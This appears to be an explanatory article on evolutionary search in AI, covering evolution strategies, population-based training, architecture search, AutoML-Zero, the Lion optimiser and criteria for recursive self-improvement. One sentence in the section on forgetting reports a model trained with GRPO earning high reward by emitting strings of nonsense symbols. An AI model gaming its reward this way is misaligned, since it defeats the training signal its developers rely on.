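# Evolutionary search as a way for AI to improve AI, and the cost of learning in simulation

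## What is evolutionary search, and how could it improve AI?

Evolutionary search is a way of finding good designs by repeated trial and selection. A computer program holds a collection of candidate designs, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, drops the weaker candidates and repeats the process with the rest. The idea comes from natural selection, but the method works on anything a program can alter and score, such as a list of numbers, the shape of a wing or a piece of software. Many parts of an AI system meet that condition, so researchers have long asked whether evolutionary search could improve AI, and perhaps also the methods used to improve it.

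The loop has four parts. The *population* is the current set of candidates. *Variation* produces new ones, either by randomly changing one parent (mutation) or by combining parts of two (crossover). *Evaluation* gives each candidate a score, called its *fitness*. The *evaluator* is whatever computes that score, such as a program, a simulation or a benchmark. *Selection* picks the candidates used to make the next variants.

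In a toy example of the loop, each candidate is a single number, and its fitness is 100 minus its distance from 37. The search procedure has access only to the scores, not to the number 37. It starts with five random numbers, keeps the two with the highest scores, and replaces the other three with copies of those two, shifting each copy by a random amount of up to 10.

| | Candidates | Fitness | Kept |
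|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 4, 15, 22, 48, 61 | 67, 78, 85, 89, 76 | 48 and 22 |
| Generation 2 | 48, 22, 41, 53, 30 | 89, 85, 96, 84, 93 | 41 and 30 |

The newcomers in the second generation are 41 and 53, both altered copies of 48, and 30, an altered copy of 22. The best score has risen from 89 to 96 and the average from 79 to 89.4. Changing 48 to 53 lowered the score, but selection removed the 53, so it did no lasting harm. No step in the procedure calculates which way to move. The method can be used on many problems because it needs only a score, not a theory of what produces the score. But it requires a lot of testing, since the only way to learn that a change is bad is to test it.

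### Where the cost lies

The two generations above took eight evaluations: five at the start and three for the newcomers, since the survivors kept their old scores. Each evaluation was a subtraction. Now suppose that the number is a setting for training a neural network, and that fitness is the accuracy of the network after training. Shifting the number is still almost free, but scoring it takes a whole training run. If a run takes ten hours, the same eight evaluations take eighty hours of computing, practically all of it in the evaluator. Hence a rule of thumb:

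total cost = number of candidates evaluated × cost of one evaluation

Running the candidates side by side on many machines shortens the wait without reducing the bill. Chance raises the bill. A simulated robot may do well on one trial and fall over on the next, and a search that averages sixteen trials per candidate pays sixteen times as much. Savings have to come from testing fewer candidates, which requires better guesses about what to change, or from cheaper tests, such as a statistical model that predicts the result of a training run from partial information. (The formula leaves out the cost of making the variants. That is safe for random edits, and less safe when a large language model writes each one.)

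A test that is easy to run is useful only if its scores are reliable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement and found that the evaluator's reliability was the bottleneck in every category. Training a model on its own output works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but degrades where no program can.

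### What can evolve in an AI system

Almost every part of an AI system that engineers normally design or train could serve as the candidate.

| What varies | What one evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output | Run the network on the task |
| Training settings, such as the size of each learning step | Train a network, then test it |
| Architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections | Train a network of that shape, then test it |
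| Learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights in response to experience | Train networks by that rule on several tasks, then test them |
| Agent code, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control program around a language model | Run the agent on a set of tasks |
| Training environment, a simulated world or a set of exercises | Train learners in it, then measure what they learned |

The table shows a trade-off between the size of a candidate and the time needed to score it. A set of weights is quick to score, but a large network has billions of weights to get right. A learning rule may be only a few lines long, but scoring each candidate rule takes many training runs.

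Searching for a learning rule is also the clearest case of one search inside another. In the *inner loop*, a network practises a task and its weights change. The *outer loop* searches over designs for the systems that learn, and testing each design takes at least one complete inner loop. With 100 candidate rules, 20 tasks per rule and one hour per task, a single generation takes 2,000 hours. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) uses Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber's definition, in which a meta-learning algorithm draws on experience to change a learner so that the learner gains more from further experience.

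Two loops are useful because the outer one can be wasteful while the inner one learns efficiently. In *AI-GAs*, an essay on algorithms that generate AI, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) compares the outer loop to biological evolution, which was slow and used enormous numbers of trials, yet produced animals that learn from a handful of examples. The outer loop can also use calculus instead of evolution. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a well-known method, works backwards through the inner training run to find starting weights from which a few ordinary training steps are enough for a new task.

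### Why a search keeps more than the best

Keeping the top scorers works in the toy case because fitness rises steadily towards 37 from either side. If there were a second, lower peak at 5, the search could settle there, because every small shift away from 5 would lower the score. Such a trap is called a *local optimum*, and a score that leads a search into one is called deceptive. A score can also give no guidance. Clune borrows an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Breeding bacteria for performance on IQ tests would get nowhere, because every organism would score the same until one had roughly a child's intelligence. Invention has the same difficulty. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food faster would probably not have produced it.

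One remedy is an *archive*, a store of past candidates, including some that are not the best, from which the search can make new variants. The kind of variety in the archive matters. Two networks with quite different weights may both make a robot fall over immediately, so Lehman and Stanley measured variety in behaviour rather than in weights. Their Novelty Search ignored the task score and rewarded only behaviour that the search had not yet produced. It succeeded on some deceptive problems that a search for high scores failed to solve.

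A search that rewards only novelty does not favour better-performing candidates. *Quality-diversity* methods select for performance locally, by dividing the space of behaviours or body types into regions and keeping the best candidate found in each. A search over robot bodies might return the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If a variant of one robot falls in a different region and beats the best robot there, it replaces that robot. This "goal switching" lets a line of designs that is stuck in one region progress through another. The search requires extra evaluations because it also explores candidates far from the overall best, in the hope that some will lead to better designs.

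*Open-ended* search generates new problems as well as solutions. One example is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), built by Clune and his colleagues, which begins with an easy obstacle course and one simulated robot. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap, and discards the new course if it is too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them. If the course is kept, the best available robot trains on it while the older pairs of robots and courses continue in parallel. Robots that had trained on one course often replaced robots that were stuck on another. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps, so it could never have produced a robot that swims. Programs that improve by playing against themselves are limited in the same way, since no amount of self-play at Go will produce a system that can drive.

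### Getting better at a task, and getting better at improving

All the searches described so far can run for a million generations without getting any better at searching. *Recursive improvement* is a change that makes a system better at producing further improvements, as well as better at its task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing ever better machines. It traces the distinction between task performance and capacity to improve to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s.

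*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an exact criterion for a single step of recursive improvement. First, the system must have helped to make its successor, meaning that changing some part of the system changes how the successor is made. Second, the successor must either make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needs, or make a larger one with the same work and information. Full recursive improvement also requires such gains to continue over successive generations, with the evaluator and the way of counting work held fixed.

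Suppose system A uses 1,000 evaluations to build B, which scores 10 points higher than A. B then builds C, which scores 10 points higher than B. If B needed only 600 evaluations, that is evidence that the capacity to improve has grown. If it needed 1,000, C is the best system yet, but there has been no recursive gain. If it needed 1,500, improvement is getting harder, even though the score rose by 10 points each time.

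Much depends here on what counts as a "comparable" advance, since the step from 70 to 80 may be harder or easier than the step from 60 to 70. Sunehag measures each step from the system that produced it. With a fixed target of, say, 75 points, B would look like a better improver than A merely because it started closer. He also warns against inferring recursion from faster progress alone, which can happen because more people and machines are working on the problem, even while each comparable advance takes more work.

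An experiment therefore has to separate the effect of a better improver from the effects of chance and the rest of the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends starting the old and revised improvers from the same learner, with the same resources, and comparing the gains on held-out tasks over independent runs. Otherwise the revised improver may produce larger gains because of a better dataset, or may work only with the learner it developed alongside. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control that keeps the original improver while the rest of the system improves. If the full system outperforms this control, revising the improver contributed to the gain.

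Few experiments meet that standard. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that repeated optimisation alone does not show that a system is improving recursively. They found systems that became better at producing later updates in limited settings, some with agents that edit their own code, but they found no reliable acceleration.

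### Clune's case for generating AI

Turing (1950) proposed this idea before computers could test it. He estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to write a program to match an adult mind, and suggested writing a simpler "child machine" and educating it instead. The experimenter would try one such machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a mutation to fix it.

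John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) gave population search a mathematical basis, and the genetic algorithm grew out of that work. In his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber treated every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. The methods for improving those strategies could be improved in turn. Schmidhuber (2017) summarised the design as genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, applied recursively to itself. He acknowledged in the thesis that the computers of the time were far too weak for the more ambitious version.

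Clune turned these ideas into a research programme. He argued that most of the field was following a "manual path" of discovering the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then fitting them together. He listed dozens of candidate blocks and doubted that anyone had a plan for combining them. Blocks interact, and serious attempts had combined only about six to thirteen. His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It needs to learn architectures and learning rules, and automatically generate environments to learn in. He thought the environments were the hardest and least studied part. In one small but encouraging early result, a network trained to generate practice data produced examples from which another network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than from the real images.

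He thought the generating path was more likely to arrive first, though with high uncertainty, and expected hand design to give the more useful systems until then. His main reason was the record of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system by hand, then designed the features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let it learn everything, and the results were better. Architectures seemed to be moving from hand design to learning too. Simple methods that can use more computing power also tend to do better as computing gets cheaper. And evolution, an unintelligent process, had already produced general intelligence once.

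These arguments are not equally strong. Vision systems could be evaluated easily and clearly against correctly labeled photographs. A generator of environments has no comparable test, and Clune said he did not know what its fitness function should be. His best suggestion was to reward environments in which agents from earlier environments learn faster than beginners would and still have something left to learn. Seven years later, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes research on generating environments as very sparse, though attention has begun to shift towards it. We know from evolution that the process can work with the resources evolution used, but not whether it can work with fewer.

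He also objected to the label "evolutionary" for his proposal, because gradient methods could drive the outer loop just as well. The argument doesn't need recursive improvement either. The outer loop could remain as simple as natural selection and still produce better and better learners, if someone can afford to run it.

Clune called the computation behind natural evolution "unfathomable". He predicted that understanding what environments contributed to evolution would reduce the amount needed by orders of magnitude, but said that how much would remain was an open question. He also conceded that hand design, which uses computation more efficiently, might produce general AI before the hardware for his approach exists.

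## How does selection train a neural network without gradients?

Engineers normally train a neural network by *backpropagation*. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. This gives the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight, where each entry is the rate at which the error changes as that weight rises. A network with a billion weights gets a billion directions from one run forwards and one run backwards. Selection gets much less from each test. If a network scores 62 and a mutated copy scores 64, the copy is better, but nothing in those two numbers identifies which of its changed weights helped and which did harm. (Natural selection works under the same shortage of information.)

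*Evolution strategies* make up for this by testing many random changes and combining the scores into an estimate of the gradient.

### The estimator

Call the network's list of weights θ and its score F(θ). The program makes n candidates. For candidate i it draws a list of random numbers εᵢ, one per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and gives the candidate the weights θ + σεᵢ. The *noise scale* σ sets how far the candidates lie from θ. After scoring them all, the program computes

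estimated gradient = (1 / nσ) × the sum of F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ over all candidates

and moves θ a short way in that direction. No candidate survives. Each one pulls the weights towards its own noise in proportion to its score, so selection becomes a weighted average.

This works because the score is nearly a straight-line function of the weights around θ when σ is small. If g₁ is the true slope for the first weight, g₂ for the second and so on, a candidate scores about F(θ) + σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + …). We can recover g₁ by multiplying this score by ε₁ and averaging over many draws. The term F(θ)ε₁ averages to zero because ε₁ is as often negative as positive. Products such as ε₂ε₁ also average to zero because the two numbers are independent. That leaves σg₁ε₁², which averages to σg₁ because ε₁² averages 1. Dividing by σ gives g₁, and the same argument holds for every other weight. With a larger σ, the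 method follows the slope of a blurred score, which is the score averaged over the candidates around θ and has a slope even where the original score jumps.

Here is one step worked by hand, with two weights, θ = (1, 2), and a noise scale of 0.1. The score is 10 − (w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 1)², a formula hidden from the search. To keep the arithmetic short, every noise value is 1 or −1.

| Noise | Candidate | Score | Score × noise |
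|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 2.1) | 5.18 | (5.18, 5.18) |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.9) | 4.78 | (−4.78, −4.78) |
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 5.58 | (5.58, −5.58) |
| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | 4.38 | (−4.38, 4.38) |

The last column adds up to (1.60, −0.80). Dividing this sum by the population size, 4, and the noise scale, 0.1, gives (4, −2), which is the exact gradient at that point. Adding one tenth of the gradient to the weights moves them to (1.4, 1.8) and raises the score from 5 to 6.8.

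The answer is exact only because these four perturbations balance perfectly. The first row alone would give (51.8, 51.8), mostly because of the starting score of 5, which is unrelated to the slope. Programs therefore subtract the population's average score or, as here, test each perturbation with both signs. The first two rows together give (2, 2), which is uphill overall but moves the second weight in the wrong direction.

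### How the error grows

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated this error for a score that is locally linear in the weights. With d weights and N random directions, each tested with both signs, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For a million weights and 1,000 directions, the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient. Reducing it to the gradient's length takes about a million directions, or two million runs of the network.

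The number d need not equal the number of weights, so the method is not necessarily hopeless for large networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simple regression model that receives every input twice, with a separate weight for each copy. This doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, and evolution strategies make the same progress once the noise and the step size are smaller.

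The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the score depends on only 50 of a million weights. The estimate still moves the other 999,950 at random, but those movements don't affect the score. For the 50 that matter, the squared error is 51/N times the squared length of the gradient, just as it would be for a network with 50 weights. With N = 1,000 directions, the error is less than a quarter of the gradient's length. In a real network the score is more likely to depend on certain combinations of weights than on individual weights, but the calculation is the same. The error depends on the number of these combinations, called the *effective dimension*, which can't be determined from the size of the network.

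### Workers that exchange only scores

Salimans and his colleagues at OpenAI revived the method in 2017 as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. They spread the candidates over many processors. A computer generates random numbers from a *seed*, a short number that determines the whole sequence. Each processor had the others' seeds and could recreate their noise, so the processors had to exchange only one score per candidate. Reinforcement learning on many machines normally requires exchanging gradients, which contain one number for every weight.

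Evolution strategies taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Salimans and colleagues also tested the method on Atari video games, using 720 processors for about an hour per game, and compared the scores with published results from A3C, a reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

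The faster method needed between 3 and 10 times as much play to match A3C's final performance on most games. Each episode took only about a third as much computation because it needed no backward pass, so the total computation in the Atari comparison was about equal. On simulated robots, the method needed between 0.3 times as much data (for a swimmer) and almost 8 times as much (for a two-legged walker) to match the final performance of another reinforcement learning method.

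The method was also unreliable at first. In some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, which left too little variation for selection to act on. Small changes in the weights produced different behaviour only after the researchers changed how the network scaled its internal signals.

### Language models with billions of weights

For some years after that, most such work used networks with a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. The models had already learned language by ordinary training, and the method fine-tuned them for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The main baseline was group relative policy optimisation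 (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely.

With the same number of training evaluations for each method, evolution strategies produced the highest accuracy on all seven models. They raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On the smallest model, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO never got it above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues also tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model, but used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model.

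In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues ran the same implementation on two of the smaller models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were 4 points or less, but one was 22.

The two sets of Countdown results differ mainly in the GRPO baseline. On the 1-billion-weight Llama model, evolution strategies scored 16.8% in the first study and 15.2% in the second, while GRPO scored 14.5% and 37.6%. On the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution strategies rose from 37.3% to 53.0%, and GRPO from 14.8% to 56.4%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO code, the settings or the evaluation may be responsible. A weak baseline probably explains much of the original advantage of evolution strategies, but the results still support the claim that a population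 of 30 performs comparably to reinforcement learning on many of these tasks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports equal accuracy for the two methods.

It is surprising that 30 perturbations are enough to train a billion weights, because by the variance formula the error should be thousands of times as long as the gradient. Qiu and his colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a trained language model may have a low effective dimension. Their measurements fit this idea. On most of the models, the weight changes from Countdown training were almost indistinguishable from a random walk, yet accuracy rose sharply. With their settings, one update moves a typical weight by about 0.0001, and practically all of that movement is noise. If the steps are independent, 500 updates move it by about 0.002, which is twice the noise scale of a single perturbation.

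This drift may damage abilities that Countdown does not test, even if it does not lower the Countdown score. Abdi and his colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy continued to fall, ending about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy held steady. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had and had changed most of them, while GRPO had left about 95% almost unchanged.

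The evidence on forgetting is limited to one model and one test of older skills. A larger population would reduce the noise. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers. Evolution strategies changed the model's output less than GRPO did for a similar reward. GRPO also sometimes earned a high score by producing strings of nonsense symbols, which evolution strategies did not do. But that experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

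### Testing a million candidates at once

A larger population reduces the noise, but storing and moving a separate set of weights for every candidate is slow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary evolution strategies need about 17 million random numbers per candidate. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies them together to fill the whole matrix, which gives a *rank-one* perturbation. The graphics chip can then process all the candidates together using the shared original matrix and add a correction for each, which takes little computation. Training ran over a hundred times faster at large population sizes, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training.

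Each perturbation is now very restricted, but the update averages many of them and can change the matrix in any direction. According to Kaya and Hashemi's formula, rank-one noise in a matrix of that size adds only 0.098% to the variance. They also proved that rank-one noise can push the weights away from an optimum on specially built functions, though they found little sign of such distortion in the parts of a language model they tested.

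Sarkar and colleagues used this speed to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model did all its arithmetic in 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward. The largest population had 1,048,576 members and ran on a single graphics chip. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per character (lower is better). A transformer of similar dimensions, trained by plain backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. However, the evolved model used about 180 times as many chip-hours. The two models also had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

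EGGROLL was more competitive at fine-tuning. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. The model, RWKV-7, is a recurrent network that needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on a chip, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen transformers, which need more memory per answer, the two methods did about equally well.

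Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of remaining tests. EGGROLL tests every perturbation with both signs, while their version tests each one once and compares its score with the average of the others. In the same time, about 29 hours, a 14-billion-weight model went through about 523 updates instead of 200 and reached 52.8% on a set of mathematics problems, up from 44.7% with EGGROLL. When they used the saved tests to enlarge the population instead, the squared error of the estimate fell by half, but 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference in the final result. That is what one would expect if much of the noise lies in directions that don't affect performance on the task. These experiments compared evolution strategies only with each other, so they don't show how evolution strategies compare with GRPO.

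### Population-based training

Selection can also work alongside gradients. In *population-based training*, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, each network learns by backpropagation while selection adjusts the settings of the training. With 20 networks, the procedure might run like this:

1. Start all 20 in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the size of each learning step.
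2. After a fixed amount of training, score every network.
3. Overwrite the weights and settings of the worst few with copies from the best few.
4. Change the copied settings slightly, for example by raising or lowering the step size by 20%, and carry on training from the copied weights.

A grid search also trains 20 networks with 20 different settings, but it runs each to the end and keeps the best, so most of the computation goes into networks that the engineer discards. Population-based training moves the effort to promising networks partway through, without starting again. It also finds a schedule for the settings. A network may do best with large steps early and small ones later, and no grid of fixed settings includes that combination. Because the selection step needs only a score, it can use measures that backpropagation cannot. Jaderberg and colleagues selected translation systems directly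 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version that splits the training into short trials, which a central controller distributes over a cluster, and applies it to a speech generator.

The weakness is that selection depends only on the current score. Suppose one network takes small steps, scores 71 now and would level off at 74. Another takes large steps and scores 69 now, but would reach 80 if left alone. The procedure may replace the second network with a copy of the first and lose the chance to reach 80. Checking more often makes this worse, because slow starters have less time to catch up. Repeated copying also reduces variety, and eventually every network may descend from the same early leader. Checking less often or keeping an archive of earlier networks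 would help, but both would reduce the savings.

### When selection is the better choice

Selection makes the most sense when there is no usable gradient, as in networks with integer weights or systems where a language model calls an ordinary program partway through a task. It also suits goals that depend on several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model so that its answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Reinforcement learning could also reward such a pair, but evolution strategies need no special arrangement because they can use any score of the whole model.

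A long delay before the reward also favours selection. Standard reinforcement learning randomly varies every action and then has to work out which variations earned the reward. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of its estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies vary the weights once, before the episode starts, so the variance of their estimate does not depend on the episode's length. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem by giving less weight to distant rewards or by training a second network to predict them, but both can bias the result. This difference in variance helps explain why the two methods perform similarly in fine-tuning, where the only reward may be a right or wrong answer after hundreds of words. When a model learns to predict text, every word supplies an error from which backpropagation can compute a gradient, so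 this problem does not arise.

The remaining condition is that many candidates can easily be tested in parallel, for example with a fast simulator or a large stock of chips built for running models. Selection needs no memory for gradients, so it can also work on hardware where other methods don't fit. Sarkar and his colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on 32 chips for 12 hours and raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7% to 33%, in a setting where GRPO would have run out of memory. Their small language model, however, took 180 times as much computing as backpropagation, which is a strong reason to use backpropagation when it fits in memory and computing time is scarce.

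## Can evolution find better architectures and learning rules?

Evolution strategies adjust the weights of a network that people have designed. The same loop can also search for the design itself, or for the rule that trains the network. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at Google ran three large searches, one each for an architecture, a complete learning algorithm and an optimiser. The methods have mostly fallen out of use, but the results still show how much random mutation and selection can add to what people already know.

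### Evolving an image classifier

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) fixed the overall shape of a network and used evolution to choose the details. The network was a stack of modules called cells. One kind of cell kept the image the same size and the other shrank it. Each cell had five steps. Each step took two earlier results, applied one of eight operations to each (such as a convolution, which passes the same small filter over the whole image) and added the outputs. There are about 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two kinds of cell, counting duplicates.

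The search worked like this:

1. Train 100 networks with random cells and record their accuracy.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent. This is called *tournament selection*.
3. Copy the parent's architecture and make one random change, either reconnecting an input or replacing an operation.
4. Train the child from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
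5. Remove the oldest network, however good it is, and go back to step 2.

Removing the oldest network, even when it is a good one, protects the search against lucky scores. Suppose an architecture usually reaches 90% accuracy but once reaches 92%. If the search removed the worst networks instead, the network that scored 92% could stay for the whole experiment and produce many children. With removal by age, it disappears after 100 cycles, and its design survives only if its descendants also train well. Removal by age usually gave better results in smaller experiments, and it also helped on an artificial problem in which noisy scores were the only difficulty.

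Each search trained 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. This took 450 graphics chips about seven days, or nearly four chip-hours per network. The researchers then enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and retrained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest version, with 469 million weights, reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time, partly because of its size. A version with 87 million weights reached 82.8%, while two networks of similar size from other automated searches reached 82.7% and 82.9%. The best hand-designed network in the comparison reached 81.5%.

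Real and colleagues also ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code and the same number of networks. In the reinforcement learning runs, a second network proposed architectures and was rewarded when they were accurate. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, but evolution got halfway there in roughly half the time, and its networks took less computation to run. Random search reached a lower accuracy than either.

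### A better version of random search

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) argued that the field used weak baselines. Some studies had compared their methods with the best of only 8 or 24 random architectures, and others had trained every random architecture in full, which is slow. Li and Talwalkar sped up random search with *weight sharing*, in which all the architectures use one common set of weights and each training step updates only the weights that one randomly chosen architecture uses. They could then score thousands of random architectures without training each one separately, and train only the most promising from scratch.

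On CIFAR-10, this random search method found a network with an average error of 2.85%. DARTS, a leading method that uses gradients to choose between operations, had a published error of 2.76% in the same search space. On a language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 compared with 55.7 (lower is better), but a second run reached only 56.5. The two methods therefore performed about equally well, though the results were noisy.

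The random search took about 10 chip-days, while each evolutionary search took about 3,150. One of the evolved networks had a lower error, 2.55%, but it came from a different search space, and Li and Talwalkar did not run regularized evolution. Their result still changes how we should read the earlier success, because in a space built from good components, many random arrangements work well and a clever search method can add little. The difficulty of a search depends on how rare good designs are, so the number of possible designs, even 10²⁹, is a poor guide to it.

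### Learning algorithms from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched a space in which good designs are very rare. Each candidate was a short program in three parts. *Setup* put starting values into memory, *Predict* computed an answer from an input, and *Learn* changed the memory after seeing the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations at about high-school level, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list had no derivatives, so any use of gradients had to evolve. The search again used tournament selection and removed the oldest member.

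The researchers first measured how rare good programs were in the search space. Even when they allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program length, only about one random program in ten million beat ordinary linear regression on the simplest kind of data. Evolution found such programs five times as often. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing.

Evolution also rediscovered backpropagation. The researchers labelled data with small two-layer networks whose weights were random, and searched for a program that could predict the labels. When they scored programs on data from a single network, evolution produced a program that contained that network's weights as constants. Constants could not work across 100 tasks with different weights, so scoring programs on all of them led evolution to a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. This is less surprising given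 that the search could use only the 14 operations such a program needs, and the number of instructions was fixed.

The main experiment dropped those restrictions. It began with empty programs and allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. Half of the tasks were to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, and the other half used handwritten digits. To speed up the tests, the researchers compressed each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could then process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly by recognising duplicates and stopping poor programs early. At that rate, 10,000 cores would process roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs in five days.

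In 13 of 20 searches, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes not used in the search. The researchers then tuned the best program's constants and tested it on full-size images, giving the hand-designed methods an equal amount of computation for tuning. The evolved program scored 84.06%, the two-layer network 82.22% and a linear classifier 77.65%.

Four features explained the program's performance. It added noise to the input, multiplied input values together in pairs, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all its training steps. Removing that sum lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16. People had already invented similar techniques. The baseline was also weak, since the programs had no practical way to express convolution, which good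 image classifiers of the time relied on. Evolution had found a respectable learning algorithm almost from scratch, but there was no practical need for it.

### From an evolved program to Lion

The third search started from a working design, the AdamW optimiser. An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large gradients do not take oversized steps. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a program and filled the initial population with copies of it. Evolution then inserted, deleted and altered instructions, using 45 mathematical functions.

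A single search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only about a tenth needed a real test, because the others duplicated earlier ones. Several searches together used about 3,000 chip-days. After automatic removal of the instructions that had no effect, the program that became Lion still contained some odd steps. With g for the gradient and m and v for the two stored values, its core was:

m = 0.101g + 0.899v

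v = −0.109g + 1.109m

update = m / √(m²)

The last line divides a number by its own size, which leaves only its sign, 1 or −1. The second line has a negative coefficient, but it computes an ordinary running average. Rounding the constants and substituting the first line into it gives v = −0.1g + 1.1(0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v. The program also clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, but the researchers removed both steps without losing quality. They also removed a hyperbolic cosine, because the next pass overwrote its result.

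The simplified rule is Lion. It stores one running average, m, for each weight w:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

η is the step size, and λ controls a slight pull towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradients determine only the direction. If m is 0.5 and a new gradient of −2 arrives, c is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. Because c is still positive, the weight keeps moving in the same direction despite the opposing gradient, though m drops to 0.475.

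Lion's developers reported clear gains on images. The ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer (a hand-designed architecture borrowed from language models) rose from 75.48% to 77.44% when it was trained with Lion instead of AdamW. The gain shrank to 0.65 points when training made heavy use of altered images, which already improves results. An image generator trained with Lion matched the final quality of one trained with AdamW in 2.3 times fewer steps. Lion also stores one average instead of two, which reduced the chips needed to train one model from 16 to 8. In the most favourable comparison, a vision transformer trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW using a fifth of the pre-training computation.

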